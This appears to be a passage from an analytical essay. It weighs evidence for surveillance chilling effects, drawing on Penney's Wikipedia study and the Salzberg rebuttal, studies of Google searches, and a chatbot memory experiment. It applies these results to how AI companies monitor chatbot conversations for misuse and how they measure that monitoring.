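Penney took a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and found 48 matching articles on English Wikipedia, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Readers opened them about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one straight line to the monthly views before the leaks and another to those after, a method called interrupted time series analysis:

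views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the leaks

"After" is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, and "months since the leaks" stays at 0 until they happen. The number c measures the sudden change in June 2013, and d measures the change in the monthly trend.

Penney left out the article on Hamas for most of the analysis, because wars in Gaza had sent its readership soaring in two of the months. Views of the other 47 articles dropped suddenly by about 24%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month and then began falling by about 26,000 a month. He ran the same analysis on other articles for comparison:

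| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | −24% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that people rated most sensitive | −26% | Yes |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security | −19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% | No |

Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views, so Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the fall in views of terrorism articles to something specific to them. The comparison with domestic security articles leaves 7 points, or 18 after correcting for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. The comparison with infrastructure articles leaves 24. Terrorism articles lost more views in every comparison, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which articles are used to represent normal reading. A statistically significant fall in one group and an insignificant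 one in another also don't prove that the two falls differ.

### Was it the leaks or the Boston bombing?

The study became evidence in court when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used Penney as its expert. The Justice Department paid a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he called the method "deeply flawed". Both men were working for a side in the case, but anyone can check their arguments against the data.

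Salzberg's best argument is that readership began falling before the leaks. Combined views of the 47 articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and fell in May. When he moved the break in Penney's model to an earlier month, the change there was also significant. The model can therefore show that the trend in readership reversed in the first half of 2013, but not that the leaks were the reason.

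A short burst of news can even make the model show a drop that never happened. Suppose an article gets 100 views every month, except for 150 in April 2013. The April spike tilts the first line upwards, so that it reaches about 110 views by May. The model then shows a sudden fall of about 9% in June, although readership had only returned to normal. That is close to the 10-point drop that remained after Penney subtracted Wikipedia's general decline.

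Penney (2019) answered in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that the effect was clear in the four articles people had rated most sensitive, "improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate". But people also look up these subjects after a bombing. The article on ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be used in explosives, had 138,363 views that April, nearly three times its average for March and May. Penney replaced the April figure with that average and still found a fall in June. This adjusts for one extreme month, but not for interest that faded over several months.

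His objection to Salzberg's examples was stronger. Salzberg had highlighted the articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which had many readers but which few people considered risky to read.

Another of Salzberg's arguments is weaker than it looks. He found that 35 of the 48 articles peaked before May 2013 and only two peaked in May, the last month before the leaks. But even if the leaks caused a lasting drop, few articles would have peaked in May, because each could have peaked in any of the 17 months before the leaks. In all, 37 articles peaked before the leaks and 11 afterwards, which suggests that readership fell but doesn't show when.

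The drop in views of terrorism articles could have other explanations. People read less of Wikipedia in summer, and summer months made up six of the 15 months after the leaks but only three of the 17 before. Comparing terrorism articles with the rest of Wikipedia should remove some of this effect. But the comparison groups are imperfect, because views of the infrastructure articles were already falling before June while views of the terrorism articles were rising.

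The keyword list also dated from 2011 and included Al Qaeda but not the Islamic State, whose article later drew more than 600,000 views a month. If readers moved on to newer threats, views of the articles on the list would fall, just as they would if readers had become afraid. This could explain a slow decline better than a sudden one.

Penney suggested that the effect might be permanent, but his data stopped after 15 months. Salzberg found that average views from 2015 to 2018 were often as high as in the peak months before the leaks. However, his later figures included mobile readers, while Penney's covered only desktop computers, as The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes. *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third* (The ed17 and Tony1, 2014) reported that mobile readers accounted for about a third of all views. *Second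 Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) replied that later views were still at about their 2012–2014 level after correcting for this. The data give little support to a permanent chill, although new attacks, such as those in Paris in November 2015, may have brought readers back despite any fear.

### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) had people rate the sensitivity of 282 search terms, then compared Google searches for those terms in eleven countries before and after the Snowden leaks. A later version, quoted by The Intercept (2016), found that people became less likely to use terms "that they believed might get them in trouble with the U.S. government". Penney puts the fall in these searches at about 5%.

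The researchers used popular search terms for comparison, which helps to rule out a general decline in searching. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistics blog post, describes the change in the United States as small but definite, and calls a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Overall searches kept growing, while those that might interest the government fell slightly.

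Many of the terms came from the department keywords that Penney also used, so fading interest in the Boston bombing could explain part of this result as well. It is unlikely to explain why, according to Priceonomics, people outside the United States also cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", while Americans didn't. However, StatsChat reports that the change appeared only in the United States, though it may have been describing an earlier version of the study.

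Google published each term's share of all searches on a scale from 0 to 100, not the number of searches, so nobody can calculate how many fewer searches people made. Some people may also have switched to another search engine and made the same searches there. The data ended in mid-December 2013, too early to tell whether the effect lasted. Penney cites a study by Sören Preibusch that followed searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides people's identity, until January 2014. Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the leaks but the change "faded quickly".

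### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest a much larger effect than the search data. Penney cites a survey by the writers' organisation PEN America in which 28% of writers said they had cut back on or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance. In a Pew Research Center survey, 25% of Americans who knew about the surveillance said they had changed how they used technology. These percentages count people who changed anything at all, so they can't be compared directly with a 5% fall in certain searches. People also tend to exaggerate their privacy concerns in surveys, yet share personal details freely.

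Even data on actual behaviour can understate how much monitoring affects the people who know about it. If half of users had heard of the monitoring and made 10% fewer sensitive searches as a result, the total would fall by only 5%. In 2014, 87% of American adults told Pew they had heard something about the government's data collection, but only 43% had heard a lot. Chatbot users who never read a privacy policy may know even less about who can see their conversations, so their openness doesn't mean they have accepted the monitoring.

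Interest in a major news event can outweigh fear of surveillance. In July 2014, during the war in Gaza, the Wikipedia article on Hamas had 1.2 million views, about 17 times its usual number, even though the NSA's surveillance had been public knowledge for a year. Penney suggests that the war either made regular readers less cautious or attracted new ones who weren't worried about surveillance.

A chatbot user has more reason to be cautious than a Wikipedia reader, because a conversation can include her name, symptoms and plans. But she may get more from being candid, since the chatbot's answer depends on what she reveals. We therefore can't infer from the Wikipedia and Google results how much chatbot users hold back.

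### Confiding in a chatbot that remembers

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) reports a related experiment in which participants talked to a chatbot in two sessions over two days. The chatbot presented itself to some participants as a companion that remembered their earlier conversations, and to others as a stranger each time. It asked about feelings in one session and facts in the other.

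When the emotional session came first, people felt more comfortable opening up to the unfamiliar chatbot than to the familiar one. Some said the unfamiliar chatbot gave them anonymity and judged them less, while the familiar one could seem intrusive. When the factual session came first, that difference disappeared and people enjoyed the familiar chatbot more. The factual session had apparently built enough trust for people to welcome the chatbot's memory of them.

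This experiment is only indirect evidence about misuse detection because it varied whether the chatbot claimed to remember people, not whether staff might read their words or call the police. People can also feel uncomfortable and still answer every question. Still, the result suggests a risk that a chatbot that seems to forget will encourage people to confide in it while the company keeps a copy, as OpenAI can with temporary chats.

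Many people confide in monitored chatbots, including the million or more a week who, by OpenAI's estimates, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida typed his threats after OpenAI had disclosed that it reported some users to the police. But cases like his can't show how many people hold back, because plans that people keep to themselves never appear in the logs. The anger over that disclosure doesn't show this either, since angry users may have kept typing as before. Businesses that refused Anthropic's retention rule did change their behaviour, though partly because of their contracts.

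### When silence does the most harm

Holding back probably matters most on questions about health, sexuality, the law, migration or mental distress. People may take these questions to a chatbot because asking a person feels dangerous. An undocumented worker may want to know whether she can report an employer who hasn't paid her. A gay teenager may have nobody at home he can safely talk to. Neither is misusing the chatbot, and a well-designed classifier would ignore both, but they can't know that. If companies explained clearly what they look for and what they never report, fewer people would have to guess.

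Monitoring can also defeat its own purpose if it stops people in danger from confiding. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people in danger would confide in an unmonitored chatbot, and its replies alone would lead 100 of them to get help. Suppose also that monitoring lets reviewers help another 20 of every 1,000 who confide. If everyone keeps confiding, 120 people get help. But if more than one in six stop, fewer than 100 get help, which is worse than with no monitoring. Whatever the true numbers are, improving the classifier won't let it detect crises that people don't mention.

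Holding back would do more harm if the people in most danger were the first to do it. OpenAI's policy of not referring suicidal users to the police may reduce this risk, but only among users who know about the policy. School monitoring raises the same problem.

A company wants would-be attackers to hold back because they think someone may notice them, but its warnings reach everyone. In the earlier chatbot example, if a warning discouraged the same share of harmless and harmful flagged conversations, about 105 people would forgo a lawful conversation for every misuser deterred. That could still be worthwhile if the misuse were a biological attack, but not for most lesser offences.

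### Fewer flags, same harm

A chilling effect also distorts the numbers that companies use to judge their monitoring. The table starts from the same chatbot example and changes one thing at a time:

| What changes | Flags a day | Precision | Misuse on all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,949 | 0.94% | 1,000 |
| A quarter of the harmless conversations that trigger flags disappear | 75,949 | 1.25% | 1,000 |
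| Half the misuse moves to an unmonitored model | 100,474 | 0.47% | 1,000 |
| Half the misuse stops | 100,474 | 0.47% | 500 |

In the second row, virologists, novelists and worried patients have stopped asking questions. The company sees a quarter fewer flags and better precision, so it may conclude that its system has improved, although it has prevented no misuse. The Rogan–Gladen correction would also fail if it used the old false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would estimate about −25,000 cases of misuse a day, because the remaining harmless conversations are less likely to trigger a flag.

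A company can't tell from its own traffic whether misusers gave up or moved to an open model that nobody monitors. Determined and technically skilled people are the most likely to move, so the company may be left watching the careless ones. Driving an attacker to a less capable model still does some good, as a fallback from Fable to Opus does. If the other model is equally capable, the company has prevented nothing and lost its chance to notice the attacker.

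Companies could measure the chilling effect on their own users much better than Penney could on Wikipedia's. They could show a clear notice about monitoring to a randomly chosen group first and to everyone else a few weeks later, then compare how often each group raised sensitive subjects. News events would affect both groups equally. If 1% of users asked about such a subject in a given week, detecting a 5% relative fall would take about 600,000 people in each group. That is far too many for a laboratory study but less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. To find out whether people had moved to other chatbots, the companies would also need volunteers willing to share what they typed there, and few attackers would volunteer.
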